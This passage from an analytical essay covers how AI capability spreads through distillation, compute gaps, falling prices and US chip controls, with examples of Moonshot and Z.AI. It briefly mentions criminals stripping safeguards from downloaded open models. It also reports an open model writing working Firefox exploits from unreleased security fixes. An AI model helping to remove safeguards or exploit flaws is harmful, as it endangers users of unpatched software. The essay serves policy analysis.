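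A rival can gain more by training on a leading model's answers. People usually call this distillation, though it is cruder than Nvidia's method for Minitron because the rival trains only on the model's text, not its probabilities. Developers can distil R1 with only about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from conversations with Claude. In the essay's rough judgement, distillation makes training several times as efficient, which would narrow but not close a tenfold gap in compute.

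A simple calculation supports that judgement. If the frontier's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the compute and equal efficiency should be between ten and eleven months behind. Open models are about four months behind on Epoch AI's general index, which corresponds to a 2.4-fold gap in effective compute, so a developer with a tenth of the compute would have to be about four times as efficient as the leaders. In computer security, where the lag is six and a half months, the developer would have to be about 2.4 times as efficient. General test scores may overstate the ability of distilled models, since developers can train them on the kinds of question used in popular tests.

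Distillation has other limits. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A version distilled into a model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Leading companies can also block suspicious users or keep their best models private, so a low-budget developer's yearly gain from distillation depends partly on those companies' decisions.

Falling prices show that access to a given level of ability spreads quickly. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that prices fall ninefold each year, at which rate a task that costs $1 today would cost 11 cents in a year and just over a cent in two. Chips account for only a factor of 1.4, so most of the fall comes from better methods, smaller models and perhaps competition. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some of the fall comes from individual companies' own techniques, in which case prices can drop while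 those companies keep their advantage. Open models are not always much cheaper than closed ones. By Tunguz's figures, the median leading open model in July 2026 cost about 15% less to use than GPT-5.2, although the cheapest cost about 90% less.

### What chip controls can do

The United States limits sales of advanced AI chips to China to keep its lead. If scale drives the frontier, as Mertens and colleagues argue, a country with much less compute should stay behind as long as the restrictions work. Fogelson and colleagues think this holds only for abilities where unlimited improvement matters. Where a measure with an upper limit captures what people care about, the controls only delay the restricted country.

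The delay depends on whether the controls cut compute once or slow its growth. A one-off tenfold cut in compute would set back a developer whose effective compute grows 14-fold a year by less than eleven months, and the delay would never get longer. Slower growth in compute is more damaging because the developer falls further behind every year.

Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which let them avoid importing the chips. Since 19 November 2026, a new American rule has required licences for large amounts of this remote computing. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more in the worst case, where it loses all its overseas computing.

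Longer gaps between releases would leave Moonshot further behind on average, even if each new model started as close to the frontier as before. Suppose every release starts three months behind. With six months between releases, the lag grows to nine months before the next model arrives and averages six. With a year between releases, it grows to fifteen months and averages nine. The average lag would be three months longer, but it would not keep growing. If each release started further behind than the last, that would be evidence for a lasting lead. The rule is only weeks old, so no release since then can settle this.

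Compute shortages affect a company's ability to serve customers as well as train models. In July, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers for Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to meet demand (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). A company in that position has to choose between serving customers and training its next model. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI import data summarised in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

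Chips are not the only constraint on Moonshot's competitor Z.AI. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the release was delayed. One of The Business Times' sources attributed the delay partly to American companies' better safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If that is right, a better method has made up for some of the missing scale, though the company has an interest in saying so.

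Chip controls probably do less to stop rivals from finding new methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. About half could have been developed with only eight H100 chips. The original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which would cost $400 at the price used in *Meek Models*. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow rivals' progress in methods.

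That conclusion is too strong for future methods. Barnett counted only published successes, not the failed attempts before them, and found that the compute used in such experiments was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues point out that scale-dependent methods are also hard to recognise in small experiments, because their benefits may appear only in large models. The transformer took little compute to invent, but most of its benefit went to developers who could afford to scale it up. Chip controls can therefore reduce what a rival gains from a method it already knows.

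### When a fixed level of ability is dangerous

Some AI abilities become dangerous at a fixed threshold, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A company's lead offers little protection against these abilities. Even if the companies training at the largest scale reach the threshold first, others can follow once better methods and chips lower the cost enough.

The time available is probably much shorter than the simulation in *Meek Models* suggests. A criminal can download an open model that a company spent millions of dollars training and remove its safeguards, rather than train a $1,000 model from scratch and wait years for it to catch up. For this threat, how far open models lag behind the leading models matters more than how fast low-budget developers progress, and open models lag by months. Chip controls can delay the next open model, but they can't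 remove copies that people have already downloaded.

Bogaart and colleagues report that, in an Epoch AI test, Z.AI's open model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, excluding the cost of training the model. The model studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out how to exploit the flaws they repaired. A defender with a better model can find flaws sooner, but in this case the attacker could also use each repair to find the flaw. Getting updates to users faster would help more than a further lead in capability.

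Other harms have no fixed threshold. An attacker may want to hit more targets, work faster or adapt to an active defender, and a better model could keep helping with each. Here the frontier developer's lead remains valuable, and restricting an attacker's compute does more than delay the harm.

The spread of capable models also changes what it would take to keep AI under control. Fogelson and colleagues point out that if many developers get close to the frontier, safety may depend on the average model or on the worst one. Wide access may improve safety if well-behaved models can jointly defend against a few bad ones. But if a single uncontrolled model could cause a catastrophe, every additional developer adds risk that careful work at the leading companies can't remove.
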